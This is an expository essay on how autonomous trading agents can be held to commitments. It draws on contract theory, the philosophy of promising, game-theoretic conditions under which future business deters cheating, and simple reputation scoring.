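For Singh, the terms for cancelling a commitment matter as much as the conditions for satisfying it. In traditional database software, commitments are irrevocable, which Singh considers too limiting for autonomous agents. A policy could forbid cancellation, allow it at will or attach a condition. The marketplace might let the seller cancel only if it commits to a full refund, so the consequence of not delivering would be another commitment. Singh defines "ought" as a commitment to the group as a whole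 that the debtor can never cancel, although the group can release the debtor from it.

A seller that neither delivers nor cancels has violated its commitment. Singh wants violations judged by the facts, not by what either party believes. Committing to make the sky green, for example, is different from committing to make it look green to the creditor. Likewise, a seller that sends random numbers has not delivered the data, even if the buyer takes a week to notice.

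This approach needs a record of commitments and a group whose rulings the members accept. It preserves more of the original duty than Anderson's formula, because it identifies the creditor and allows for release and transfer. But it contains no penalty, so somebody still has to apply a sanction if the seller ignores both the commitment and the marketplace's ruling.

### Paying to leave

Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, write the consequence of leaving into the contract as a penalty. Their *levelled commitment contract* sets out what each party will do, the price of the work, and a penalty for each side. Either party can leave by paying its penalty to the other, which cancels both the work and the payment for it.

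The data seller's contract might be: *The seller delivers the file within 24 hours for $10. The seller may leave by paying the buyer $3, and the buyer may leave by paying the seller $1.* If the seller's server breaks down and delivery would cost $15, the seller would lose $5 by delivering but only $3 by leaving. It therefore leaves, and the buyer can put the $3 towards a file from someone else.

The penalties in an ordinary contract are usually there to make people keep it. Sandholm and Lesser want agents to leave a contract when a better offer comes along, and they show that this can make new deals possible. In their example, a client needs a task done and expects to find another supplier at a price between 0 and 100, with every price equally likely. The supplier expects other work paying between 0 and 110. On average, the client would pay 50 elsewhere and the supplier would earn 55, so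 no price in a binding contract suits both.

Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with an exit penalty of 30 for the client and 20 for the supplier. The client will leave if it finds a price below 22.5, which has a probability of 22.5 per cent. When both sides can leave by paying their penalties, the client's expected cost falls from 50 to about 46 and the supplier's expected income rises from 55 to about 62, so both would sign.

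However, the parties sometimes keep a contract that it would be more efficient to break. Suppose the supplier has to decide first and has an outside offer of 80. If it left, it would pay its penalty and keep 60, which is more than the contract price. But if it waits, the client may leave first, and the supplier then gets both the 80 and the client's penalty of 30. The supplier therefore stays unless its offer is above about 87.

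The main advantage of this method is that nobody has to judge excuses. If a contract waived delivery whenever the server was down, a seller could lie about its server. Under a levelled contract, the seller pays a penalty and leaves. Some disputes about timing remain, because an agent that was also planning to leave can pretend it meant to stay once it hears the other is leaving, and collect the penalty. Without a trusted third party, each agent therefore wants to announce its decision last. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that the two exchange encrypted decisions first and the keys afterwards.

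Mitsubishi has applied these contracts to an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan. Bo An and Victor Lesser (2011) later considered agents that negotiate the exit penalty along with the price.

Such a contract depends on a payment channel that can collect the penalty. A seller that takes $10 in advance and disappears has not paid the penalty, and its duty to pay is itself a "must" that needs enforcing. Dignum and colleagues mention an agent that responds to a burdensome obligation by leaving the country. To make sure the penalty can be collected, the marketplace could hold the buyer's payment and a deposit from the seller.

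The method also removes the difference between breaking a rule and choosing to accept a consequence instead of complying, and a duty that anyone can escape this way is arguably no longer a duty. This does little harm when the rule is about delivering a file on time and the buyer can get the file elsewhere. The method would be a bad way to write a rule against selling buyers' personal data, because a marketplace wants sellers to obey that rule even when breaking it would be profitable.

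### A promise, an assessment and a decision

The last translation uses promise theory and removes the need for a court or a payment channel. The data seller's rule becomes a sequence of separate steps:

1. The seller promises the buyer that it will deliver the file within 24 hours of payment.
2. The buyer accepts the promise and pays.
3. After 24 hours, the buyer checks whether the file has arrived and records the result.
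4. The buyer uses its record to decide whether to buy from this seller again.

If the buyer also announces its policy in advance, the seller knows the likely consequence of not delivering.

The yoghurt plant uses a simple version of the last two steps. The plant's agent keeps an "image" of each filling station, an assessment based on its own direct experience with that station. It can lower this image after poor work, and after five failures in a row it leaves the station out of later orders. Both sanctions change only the plant agent's own records and choices, so the station's agent does not have to cooperate.

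This version needs little more than a memory, a way to recognise the seller next time and another seller to buy from. The buyer can see for itself whether its file has arrived, but it may judge the seller wrongly. If the buyer's software deleted the file by mistake, the buyer would blame an honest seller, and the seller could not appeal, whereas Singh's scheme would let it. A buyer that has been cheated also gets no compensation, and unless it tells others, the seller can cheat the next customer too.

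The size of the penalty is also uncertain, because it depends on how much business the seller expected and on how the buyer interprets the failure. In an example from Dignum and colleagues, Al is obliged to do a trivial task for Bob. Al would lose little by leaving it undone, but could lose a great deal by not telling Bob, because Al would seem unreliable. Similarly, a data seller that reports a broken server after two hours may keep a customer it would have lost by staying silent, even though it misses the deadline either way.

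## Is a duty backed only by consequences still a duty?

If a data seller reports a broken server to keep a customer, it does the right thing for a commercial reason. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether such reasons can amount to a duty. Some reduce the duty to keep a promise to the loss one suffers for breaking it, much as Anderson defined obligation by a sanction. Their opponents reply that the prospect of loss gives someone a motive to keep a promise but does not explain why breaking it is wrong.

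### Hume and Holmes

Thomas Hobbes thought promises get their strength from fear of what follows if they are broken. He concluded that nobody can safely do their part first without a government to enforce agreements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains. A buyer that pays before it receives the file is in this position.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume wrote that someone who says "I promise" accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again in case of failure", the same penalty that backs a soft obligation. He thought people soon learn that they all gain if they keep their word, and that this shared interest is enough to start the practice of promising.

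But for Hume, interest is only the first obligation to keep a promise. Self-interested people could begin to keep promises because of it, but he expects them to develop a moral feeling as well, with help from education and politicians, and to disapprove of those who break promises. For a program that only calculates its losses, interest remains the only obligation.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that the legal duty to keep a contract is only "a prediction that you must pay damages" if you break it. He advised lawyers to look at the law as a "bad man" would, caring only about its material consequences and seeing no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. According to *Holmes's Path*, a law article, the bad man treats a contract as an option to perform or pay damages. The levelled commitment contracts of the previous section offer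 the same option, with the price agreed in advance.

Holmes cites an old English case about a man who had promised to grant a lease. Lord Coke objected that forcing the man to grant it would defeat his intention to choose between granting the lease and paying damages.

Holmes did not extend this claim to morality. The bad man's viewpoint was a device for studying law, which Holmes called the "external deposit of our moral life". Holmes also set aside cases in which a court orders someone to perform and imprisons them if they refuse. *The Path of the Law* therefore supports treating a contract as a list of consequences when giving legal advice, but not the broader claim that duties are nothing more than their consequences.

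### Hart and Scanlon

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a threat alone does not create an obligation. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart considers a gunman who orders someone to hand over money. Hart says the victim *is obliged* to pay but does not *have an obligation* to pay. According to course notes from Pomona College, Hart held that obligations come from rules, not threats. People who accept a rule see a breach as justifying criticism or punishment, not just as a sign that punishment is likely.

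The threat of lost business can work like the gunman's threat. Suppose several large buyers warn the data seller that they will leave unless it hands over a rival's customer list. The seller might lose as much by refusing as it would by cheating, but it has no obligation to hand over the list. By contrast, buyers who leave a seller because it did not deliver can justify leaving by a standard they apply to every seller. On Hart's account, a soft obligation is a real obligation if enough agents treat the rule as such a standard, even if the seller considers only what it would lose.

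The philosopher T. M. Scanlon focuses on the person who received the promise. Under Scanlon's Principle F, the data seller has a duty to deliver the file if it deliberately leads the buyer to expect it, knowing that the buyer wants to be sure of getting it. The seller must intend to give this assurance, and both sides must understand what is going on. The duty holds unless the buyer releases the seller or the seller has a special justification. Breaking the promise is wrong because it amounts to deceiving the buyer, even if the buyer loses no money.

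Scanlon argued against the view that promise-breakers mainly harm the general practice of promising. That view seems to leave out the person they let down. A penalty of lost business has the same problem, since it does nothing for the cheated buyer.

But Scanlon's account may be circular. If the duty depends on the buyer's trust, the buyer cannot trust the seller *because* the seller has a duty. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace pressed this objection and proposed a combined account. Roughly, people trust a promise because of the practice of promising, and breaking the promise wrongs them because it betrays that trust.

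This combination also suits soft obligations. The seller would lose business by cheating, which gives the buyer a reason to expect delivery, and a seller that invites the buyer to rely on this expectation wrongs the buyer if it cheats. The loss of business explains the buyer's trust, so it does not also have to explain why cheating is wrong. Neither part works well for a seller that has cheated so often that nobody believes it. Such a seller has little business left to lose, and its promises no longer create any expectation, so it is hard to say on Scanlon's account why they still bind it.

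Bergstra and Burgess point out that Scanlon assumes both parties are human beings capable of moral reflection. A simple sales program is not capable of this, but its owner is, so a cheated buyer can still hold the owner responsible.

### Prices and sanctions

The dispute matters in practice when cheating is profitable. The data seller gains an extra $8 each time it takes the money and delivers nothing. If cheating costs it $6 in later sales, a seller that treats those lost sales only as a price will cheat every time, while one that sees delivery as a duty may deliver anyway.

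In *Models of Morality in Law and Economics*, the legal scholar Robert Cooter (1998) distinguishes a price, which attaches to an act that people may choose to do, from a sanction, which attaches to a forbidden act. Holmes's bad man treats the two as the same. The difference affects behaviour because a sanction makes a person's loss jump at the line between permitted and forbidden acts.

Suppose the marketplace charges the data seller 10 cents for every hour it takes to deliver. This charge is a price, so the seller will weigh each hour against whatever else it could be doing. Suppose instead that the marketplace suspends any seller that takes more than 24 hours, and that suspension costs a typical seller $500. Almost every seller that can meet the deadline will meet it. Reducing the loss to $400 would have little effect on sellers' behavior, while moving the deadline to 12 hours would have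 a large one. Cooter concludes that lawmakers need to draw the line in the right place but can make moderate mistakes about the size of a sanction, because most people will still comply.

This argument works even for an agent with no conscience, as long as the jump is much larger than the gain from cheating. Cooter adds that people internalise rules, and cites evidence from social psychologists that respect for the law does more than fear of punishment to make people obey. In Cooter's view, law without much central control works best when people obey unprompted and help to enforce it. A marketplace of purely calculating agents would lack this help, because buyers would report a cheat only if they gained from doing so.

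Cooter first drew the distinction in a 1984 article, "Prices and Sanctions". According to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a digest of it in the American Enterprise Institute's journal *Regulation*, Cooter recommends a sanction when officials know what people should do but cannot easily measure the harm in each case. Cooter recommends a price when they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best. A marketplace could therefore charge for searches that slow down its servers and forbid the sale of buyers' personal data.

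The digest also explains that a price usually depends on the harm done, whereas a sanction usually depends on the offender's state of mind. A marketplace cannot observe a visiting program's intentions, but it can look for patterns in the program's behavior. If a seller fails only on its most expensive orders, for example, the failures are probably deliberate rather than caused by server trouble.

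### The day-care experiment

People may also treat a sanction as a price. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. The contract specified no penalty for lateness.

For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres and left the other four without one. A parent who was at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, or about $2.70. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, and a baby-sitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

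The average numbers of late arrivals per centre per week were:

| Centres | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall when it ended. The number in the last four weeks of the study did not differ significantly from the number in the later weeks of the fine, after parents had got used to it.

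Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and cannot rule out either. One is about social norms. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they should not abuse. Once the fine began, they may have seen it as a service they could buy, and kept this view after the fine ended.

The other explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Some owners might expel a child whose parents were often late, while others would never do more than charge a fine. Parents did not know which kind of owner they had, so they were careful. When the fine appeared, they concluded that the owner was lenient and would do nothing worse. The extra time was worth more to them than 10 shekels, so they came late more often. Cancelling the fine gave them no reason to think the owner had become stricter.

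A designer can learn little from the social-norms explanation about a program that feels no shame, although it may apply to the program's owner. The information explanation applies more directly, because it assumes that parents are perfectly rational and selfish. A calculating program could draw the same conclusion from a small late fee if it had been unsure whether lateness would lead to suspension. It would have nothing to infer if the marketplace had already published every penalty. The experiment did not test software, so this is an argument by analogy.

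Fines do not always have this effect on parents, either. In later online surveys, people who imagined facing such a fine said they would be late less often. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report a real case from Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began to fine late parents at its 32 municipal centres in January 2013. Late collections fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents about the scheme, and it stressed the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

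Because the town introduced all these features together, nobody can tell which reduced lateness. But the possibility of exclusion fits the information explanation, since parents had no reason to think the fine was the worst that could happen. A marketplace that introduces a $3 late fee would be wise to announce that it will still suspend sellers that are often late.

### When nobody sees the breach

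Designers can reply that an open system has to rely on agents' outward conduct because it cannot observe anything else. Bergstra and Burgess describe a promise as an action backed by trust and reputation. If equipment performs worse than its supplier promised, users will trust that supplier's next promise less, and they can do so without knowing anything about the supplier's conscience.

Holmes took a similar view of contracts in *The Path of the Law*, where he argued that a contract depends on what the parties say rather than what they privately mean. Suppose two people sign a contract for a lecture without setting a date. One expects the lecture within a week, and the other thinks the lecturer can wait until it is ready. A court will require it within a reasonable time, although neither of them meant that.

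The designers are right that if two sellers always deliver exactly what they promised, the buyer loses nothing by not knowing which of them acts from duty. But a seller's conduct also includes things that no buyer sees. Suppose a seller of weather records can save money by inventing one record in every hundred, and no buyer can tell. A seller that considers only consequences will invent the records and still have a perfect rating, just like a seller that supplies only real data because it believes it owes that to its buyers.

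If a duty is only a prediction of a penalty, the first seller has no duty to supply those real records, because no penalty will follow. Hart thought such cases showed that the prediction theory was wrong. Someone who owes military service still owes it after fleeing the country or bribing the police, even with no chance of being punished. The same seems true of the data seller, since a buyer that discovered the invented records years later would think the seller had cheated from the beginning.

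Hume recognised the problem in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), which describes a "sensible knave" who is generally honest but cheats whenever it is safe. Hume admitted that such a person would be hard to convince by argument, and relied instead on honest people finding such cheating repugnant.

A designer can make cheating riskier. For example, the marketplace could check some of the weather records against another supplier's, which would discourage the seller from inventing any. Such checks can't help if the breach leaves no trace, as when a buyer privately passes a copy of the file to a competitor. The seller then depends on the buyer's owner to want the rule kept even when nobody is watching, and the seller can't tell from the buyer's record whether the owner does. Where other agents are likely to discover a breach, they can rely less on the owner's conscience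 and more on the future business the owner would lose.

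## When does the loss of future dealings outweigh the gain from cheating?

The data seller charges $10 for a file that costs it $8 to collect and send, so it earns $2 from an honest sale and $10 from cheating. Its owner has to weigh the extra $8 today against the $2 profit on each future sale that the seller would lose.

### The basic condition

A profit next month is worth less than the same profit today, partly because the next sale may never happen. Economists represent this with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round's payoff counts today. Call it d. If d is 0.9, a $2 profit on the next sale counts as $1.80 today, and a $2 profit on the sale after that counts as $1.62. A seller that always delivers can then expect

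2 + 2d + 2d² + 2d³ + … = 2/(1 − d)

With d at 0.9, this comes to $20. The current sale provides $2, and the other $18 is the seller's *continuation value*, the present worth of all its future dealings.

Now suppose that buyers always discover a breach and never buy from the cheat again, a policy that game theorists call a grim trigger. A seller that cheats gets $10 and nothing afterwards, so honesty pays if

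2/(1 − d) ≥ 10

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 2 ≥ 10(1 − d), so 1 − d is at most 0.2 and d must be at least 0.8.

The extra $8 from cheating equals the profit from four honest sales, so the seller's future sales must be worth at least $8 in today's money to deter it. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the theory, gives the general rule that the gain from one breach must not exceed d/(1 − d) times what the cheat loses in each later round. For the data seller, that means 8 ≤ 2d/(1 − d), which again requires a d of at least 0.8.

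Real buyers miss some breaches, and some of them keep buying from a known cheat. Let p be the probability that buyers detect a breach, and e the share of later dealings that the seller loses when they do. The expected loss is then p times e times the seller's continuation value, and the condition becomes

8(1 − d) ≤ 2dpe

If buyers detect half of all breaches and all leave when they detect one, p is 0.5 and e is 1. The condition is then 8 − 8d ≤ d, so d must be at least 8/9, or about 0.89. The threshold is the same for a seller that plans to keep cheating until buyers catch it.

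| Chance of detection (p) | Share of later dealings lost (e) | Smallest d that keeps the seller honest | Future sales this represents, in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.976 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.998 | 400 |

Impatience alone rarely makes d as low as 0.8. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, even a seller with one customer a year would have a d of about 0.95. A much lower d usually reflects the chance that there will be no next sale, and some models in Wolitzky's survey replace the discount factor with the probability of surviving to the next round.

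### A margin worth losing

The calculation assumes that honest sales earn $2, but competition may remove that profit. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, consider a market in which consumers tell one another about every cheat at no cost. They find that even perfect word of mouth does not keep firms honest if the price has fallen to the cost of honest production, because a firm then earns nothing from honest sales and loses nothing when its customers leave. Customers who understand this will pay only for the quality they can check before they buy.

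Suppose the data seller's costs stay at $8 but its price is P. It earns P − 8 from each honest sale and P from cheating, so honesty pays if (P − 8)/(1 − d) ≥ P. This simplifies to

P ≥ 8/d

A seller with a d of 0.8 has to charge at least $10, and one with a d of 0.9 at least $8.89. At $8, no d below 1 is high enough to deter cheating. Klein and Leffler liken the premium above cost to "protection money" that consumers pay for honest service. So a buyer should be suspicious of a seller that offers the same file for $8.20, unless the seller has lower costs or an unusually secure future.

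High profits attract rivals, but rivals in this market cannot win customers by charging less, because buyers take a lower price as a sign of cheating. Firms compete instead by spending the premium on things that would lose their value if customers left, such as a sign with the firm's name or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like collateral, which the firm forfeits if it cheats and its customers leave. Even an advertisement with no facts about the product can therefore be informative, since it shows that the firm has spent money it could recover only through future sales.

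The premium fails to deter cheating if a seller can greatly expand its sales before other buyers find out. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, Klein and Leffler's condition allows a cheating firm to increase its output by up to 20 times its honest output. They considered this a mild requirement, because most producers' costs rise steeply when they expand that much. This assumption is less safe for software, since a program can send random numbers to a thousand buyers at almost the same cost as to one. If the data seller could collect 100 payments before the first buyer complained, it would take $1,000, and d would have to be at least 0.998. A marketplace could prevent this by limiting how many outstanding orders a seller may have.

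### Known endings and other places to go

Suppose everyone knows that the data seller will close after its tenth sale. It will cheat the tenth buyer, because there is no eleventh sale to lose. The tenth buyer can foresee this and will not buy, so the ninth sale becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it. Working backwards, buyers conclude that they should never buy from this seller.

Klein and Leffler point out that this argument works only if buyers know the end date in advance. If buyers know only that every seller closes eventually, the premium can still keep most sales honest, although a few buyers will deal with a seller on its last day. The problem is harder when only the seller knows the date. If d is at least 0.8, such a seller does better to earn $2 now and take $10 later than to take $10 now, so it stays honest until its final sale and then cheats. A perfect record does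 not protect buyers from this. Holding back the last few marketplace payments to any seller that is closing its account would help.

Exclusion also deters less when the seller can trade elsewhere. If an excluded seller could earn $1 a round on another marketplace, it would lose only $1 a round by cheating, and d would have to rise from 0.8 to 8/9 to deter it. If it could earn $2 elsewhere, exclusion would not deter it at all. Wolitzky traces this point to a 1984 model of employment by Shapiro and Stiglitz, in which firms pay workers more than they could expect after dismissal, because otherwise dismissal would be no threat. Rachel Kranton later argued that the growth of markets can undermine long-term relationships for the same reason. A second marketplace that ignores the first one's records reduces what a seller loses by cheating, though it benefits honest sellers and buyers in other ways.

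### Getting strangers to join in

If a seller has ten equally good customers and only the one it cheated leaves, it loses a tenth of its business, and d must be at least 0.976 for that loss to outweigh the gain from cheating. If d is lower, deterring the seller also requires a penalty from buyers it did not cheat.

Having many customers does not help deter cheating if the seller can cheat them all at once. Ten simultaneous orders multiply both the gain and the loss by ten, so the condition stays the same. This is Bernheim and Whinston's irrelevance result. Several customers do help if they arrive one at a time, since the seller can then lose all ten by cheating one for $8. Selling different products can also help. With a d of 0.8, the threat of losing a $2 profit deters a gain of up to $8. Suppose the seller adds a second product with the same profit, but could gain only $3 by cheating on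 it. If buyers respond to any breach by abandoning both products, they can deter a combined gain of up to $16. The second product accounts for $3 of that, so they can deter a gain of up to $13 on the first.

The economist Michihiro Kandori studied a much harder case in 1992, in which players do not recognise one another. Pei (2023) sets out the model step by step in *Lecture 16*. In each round, players meet in random pairs and see only what happens in their own pair. Both earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both cheat. A player that cheats a cooperating partner earns 1 + g, and the partner loses l. In these units the data seller's g is 4, because the $10 from cheating is five times its honest profit.

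Kandori's players use a *contagion strategy*. They cooperate until they see cheating in one of their own dealings, and then cheat everyone they meet. The first cheater's partner starts cheating too, both spread cheating to their next partners, and eventually the first cheater meets partners who cheat it back. The number of cheaters roughly doubles each round at first, so in a population of 1,000 cheating becomes widespread in about ten rounds. A player who cares enough about future payoffs will therefore not cheat first.

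But victims also need a reason to carry out the threat. A player whose partner cheats in the first round knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating, so it may gain more by slowing the contagion than by cheating strangers. Kandori's threat is credible if the loss l is so large that cooperating with a possible cheat is too risky. Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows. One mistake under this strategy also eventually destroys cooperation for everyone.

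Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) deals with both problems. At the end of each round, all players see the same random number. If it is high enough, they forgive everything and cooperate again. Ellison sets the chance of an amnesty so that the punishment is just enough to deter a first breach. Once cheating has begun, a further breach does less to speed its spread, so victims have less reason to hold back and will carry out the punishment. With these amnesties, cooperation also survives a small rate of independent mistakes. Players can also do without the random number by dividing the rounds among, for example, ten separate games. A breach in round 1 then affects only rounds 11, 21, 31 and so on, which weakens the punishment by delaying it. Without amnesties, however, even rare mistakes eventually destroy cooperation.

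These strategies do not work directly in a market with buyers and sellers. As Pei explains, a buyer that one seller has cheated will probably meet an honest seller next, so refusing to buy would only hurt the buyer. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) solves this problem with a long opening phase in which cheated buyers do not react. When the phase ends, a cheated buyer assumes that the cheating began long ago and that many others have seen it, so it expects widespread cheating and stops buying. Cooperation is therefore possible in principle among many patient traders, but real traders are unlikely to coordinate on such an intricate strategy.

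A few agents that always cheat do even more damage. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that each player has a small, independent chance of being such an agent. Cooperation then collapses in a large enough anonymous population, however patient the other players are. If each of 10,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of always cheating, there will usually be about 80 to 120 such agents. When one more agent decides to cheat, the others see almost what they might have seen anyway, so they hardly change their behaviour and the new cheat goes almost unpunished.

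Recognising partners helps only when the same pairs meet often. Otherwise, each agent learns about one partner per round, and checking on everyone in a large population would take too long. Gossip can solve this if partners tell each other what they know about everybody else before they deal. News of a cheat can then spread as quickly as Kandori's contagion, and the others can punish only the cheat.

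An open marketplace should therefore not rely on anonymous contagion. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) also describes a more practical arrangement, in which each agent carries a label such as a reputation, a membership or a licence. If the community updates these labels systematically, it can achieve any outcome that benefits everyone.

Labels work better when the punishment is a refusal to deal. If agents instead punish a cheat by cheating it in return, and the label records only each agent's own actions, an agent that punishes looks the same as one that cheats for profit. Wolitzky reports that this can make cooperation impossible, unless the label also records what the other party did. A refusal to deal avoids this confusion because agents gain nothing by refusing an honest partner.

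### Mistakes and forgiveness

Honest deliveries sometimes fail. Suppose 5 per cent of the data seller's files never arrive, and buyers cannot distinguish these failures from cheating. The seller still makes its $2 profit on a failed sale, because buyers pay in advance, but it loses all its customers after the first failure. With a d of 0.9, the expected value of honest trade falls from $20 to $13.79. The smallest d that keeps the seller honest rises from 0.8 to 0.84. If one file in five went missing, no d below 1 would be enough. Even a perfectly patient seller could expect only five sales before buyers blamed it for a failure, and would earn $10 from them, the same as from cheating once.

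Buyers can reduce this cost by making exclusion temporary. If there are no mistakes and d is 0.9, permanent exclusion costs the seller $18, far more than the $8 it would gain by cheating. Six rounds would cost it $8.43, which is enough to deter it. When 5 per cent of honest deliveries fail, exclusion has to last nine rounds because the seller's future trade is worth less. Honest trade is then worth $15.68, almost $2 more than under permanent exclusion. If d is 0.8, however, even permanent exclusion only just deters cheating, so temporary exclusion would not be enough.

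Forgiveness may also improve the information agents share. Wolitzky cites work by Ali and Miller in which temporary exclusion can lead agents to report honestly on one another, while permanent exclusion cannot.

Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, study how much honest failure a community can tolerate. In their model, a joint project sometimes fails even when both partners cooperate, and later partners see only each agent's record of successes and failures. Under the best policy they find, an agent whose project fails loses its good standing only some of the time. If one honest project in nine fails, the community can achieve at most 81 per cent of what full cooperation would bring when g is 0.4, and cooperation becomes impossible once g reaches 0.5. If g is above 1, cooperation is impossible at any failure rate.

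Fixed pairs cope better than communities as failures become more common or cheating becomes more profitable. In a community, an agent that meets a distrusted partner will not cooperate with it, so their project fails and the innocent agent's record suffers too. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities suit low-stakes dealings, such as exchanging advice, and that fixed pairs suit higher stakes.

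The data seller's g of 4 is far above Fudenberg and Wolitzky's limit. But in their model either partner can cheat, whereas a buyer that pays in advance cannot. Refusing to buy from a distrusted seller also need not damage the buyer's own record. They note that a community can do as well as a fixed partnership in a model by Bhaskar and Thomas, where only one side can cheat. Fudenberg and Wolitzky's result is therefore more of a concern for agents that work jointly than for agents that sell finished goods.

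### Starting small

An agent might also avoid punishment by leaving each partner that it cheats and finding one that knows nothing about it. In a model that Wolitzky describes, partners can separate at any time and immediately find new ones. If new partners trusted each other from the start, an agent could cheat a different partner in every round. Trust therefore has to begin after a delay of T rounds, during which neither partner gains from the relationship. With d as the chance of surviving to the next round, the delay is long enough if

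d^(T+1) ≤ d − (1 − d)g

For a g of 4 and a d of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5, and the shortest delay that satisfies the condition is six rounds. Temporary exclusion also had to last six rounds when there were no mistakes. The two periods match because a cheat that starts again with a new partner goes without profits during the delay. The delay also reduces honest newcomers' profits. Starting with six rounds without profit would reduce the data seller's expected lifetime profit from $20 to $10.63. Costly gifts at the start of a relationship, such as Wolitzky's example of wedding rings, can serve the same purpose as a delay.

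Ghosh and Ray's *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (1996) adds agents that care only about the present. Partners first test each other, then cooperate if the test succeeds. The short-sighted agents make cooperation possible because an agent that leaves a good partner risks meeting one of them next. In a simpler version that Wolitzky discusses, agents can trust each other immediately only if the share of bad partners is neither too low nor too high. A cheat can easily find another victim if there are hardly any bad partners, and trusting strangers is not worthwhile if there are too many.

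Buyers can also start with small orders instead of imposing a delay. If each order is 10 per cent larger than the last, the next sale counts for 1.1 times d, and a d of 0.73 is enough while the growth is expected to continue. Klein and Leffler also find that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium. A shrinking business requires a higher d or a larger premium, so the seller needs watching even if it has always been honest.

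Orders have to grow gradually, because a seller could build up a good record on small orders and then disappear with the payment for a large one. With a d of 0.9 and regular $10 orders, the data seller's future dealings are worth $18. If one buyer places an unusually large order, the seller can gain 80 per cent of the price by cheating, so it will deliver only if the order is worth no more than $22.50.

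### Programs that owners can replace, copy or shut down

The discount factor d depends on how likely the program's owner is to stay in business under the same account and how much the owner values later profits. It describes the owner because the owner loses those profits if customers leave, and this holds even if the owner can delete the program at any time. If the owner replaces the seller's program every week but keeps the account, customers can still punish the new program for what the old one did, so the owner has a reason to install an honest one.

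Suppose the owner's d would be 0.9 if the business were certain to continue, but there is a 10 per cent chance after each sale that the owner will close it. The effective d is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which is just high enough to keep the seller honest. If the chance of closure were 12 per cent, d would fall to 0.79 and the seller would cheat. An owner that can abandon the account and return under a new name has even less to lose by cheating.

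An owner who wants the program to protect the business has to include later sales in its goal. If the owner tells it to maximise this week's revenue, the program has a known end date every Sunday night, even if the owner hopes to trade for years.

Copying also changes the calculation. A hundred copies of the seller's program that share one account also share one record. If any of them breaches an agreement, the owner can lose the business of all of them, which is a strong reason to keep them honest. But if all the copies can cheat before buyers warn each other, they create the same problem as the seller that collected 100 payments before anyone complained. With separate accounts, each copy risks only its own customers unless buyers know that the copies have the same owner.

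Software can trade much faster than people, which favours honesty only if buyers also detect cheating quickly. In *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), the discount factor, d, moves closer to 1 as clients arrive more often. If the only risk is a 20 per cent chance each month that the owner will close the business, a seller with one sale a month has a d of 0.8, while a seller with 30 sales a month has a d of about 0.993 per sale. This advantage disappears if buyers take a month to notice a breach, because the faster seller can cheat 30 times before the first buyer reacts.

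A better reputation can make cheating more tempting. Gatta and colleagues model agents that handle clients' money for a fee, and clients entrust more to agents with better reputations. A better reputation therefore increases both the future fees an agent would lose by cheating and the amount it could steal today. In the simplest case, where each dealing barely changes the reputation and the agent posts no deposit, temptation grows with reputation if and only if the share the agent can steal exceeds the fee rate divided by 1 − d.

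In their numerical example, the agent earns a 6 per cent fee and can steal 70 per cent of what it handles, so temptation grows with reputation whenever d is below about 0.91. For the data seller, which can take $10 or earn $2, the same formula gives a threshold of 0.8, as before. A buyer that chooses the seller with the best record should therefore also compare the payment it is about to make with what that seller could expect to earn by staying honest.

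## How do agents decide whom to avoid?

A buyer rarely knows a seller's costs or how long the seller's owner plans to stay in business, so it usually can't calculate whether the seller would gain by cheating. But it can look at how often the seller has delivered before. Researchers have proposed many ways to use that record to decide whether to buy, buy and check, or refuse.

### Counting kept and broken promises

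One of the simplest comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. If a seller has kept r promises and broken s, the estimated chance that it will keep the next one is

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

The added numbers start every seller with one notional success and one notional failure. A data seller with 8 deliveries and 2 failures scores 9/12, or 0.75. A seller with no record scores 0.5. After one delivery it scores 0.67, whereas its plain success rate would already be 100 per cent.

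The rule takes its name from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible delivery rate is, given the record. The formula gives the average of that curve. A record of 80 deliveries and 20 failures scores 0.79, only slightly more than a record of 8 and 2, but its curve is much narrower, so a buyer can rely more on the score. Before there is any evidence, the curve is flat, meaning the buyer considers every delivery rate equally likely. This assumption underrates newcomers in a marketplace where most sellers are honest.

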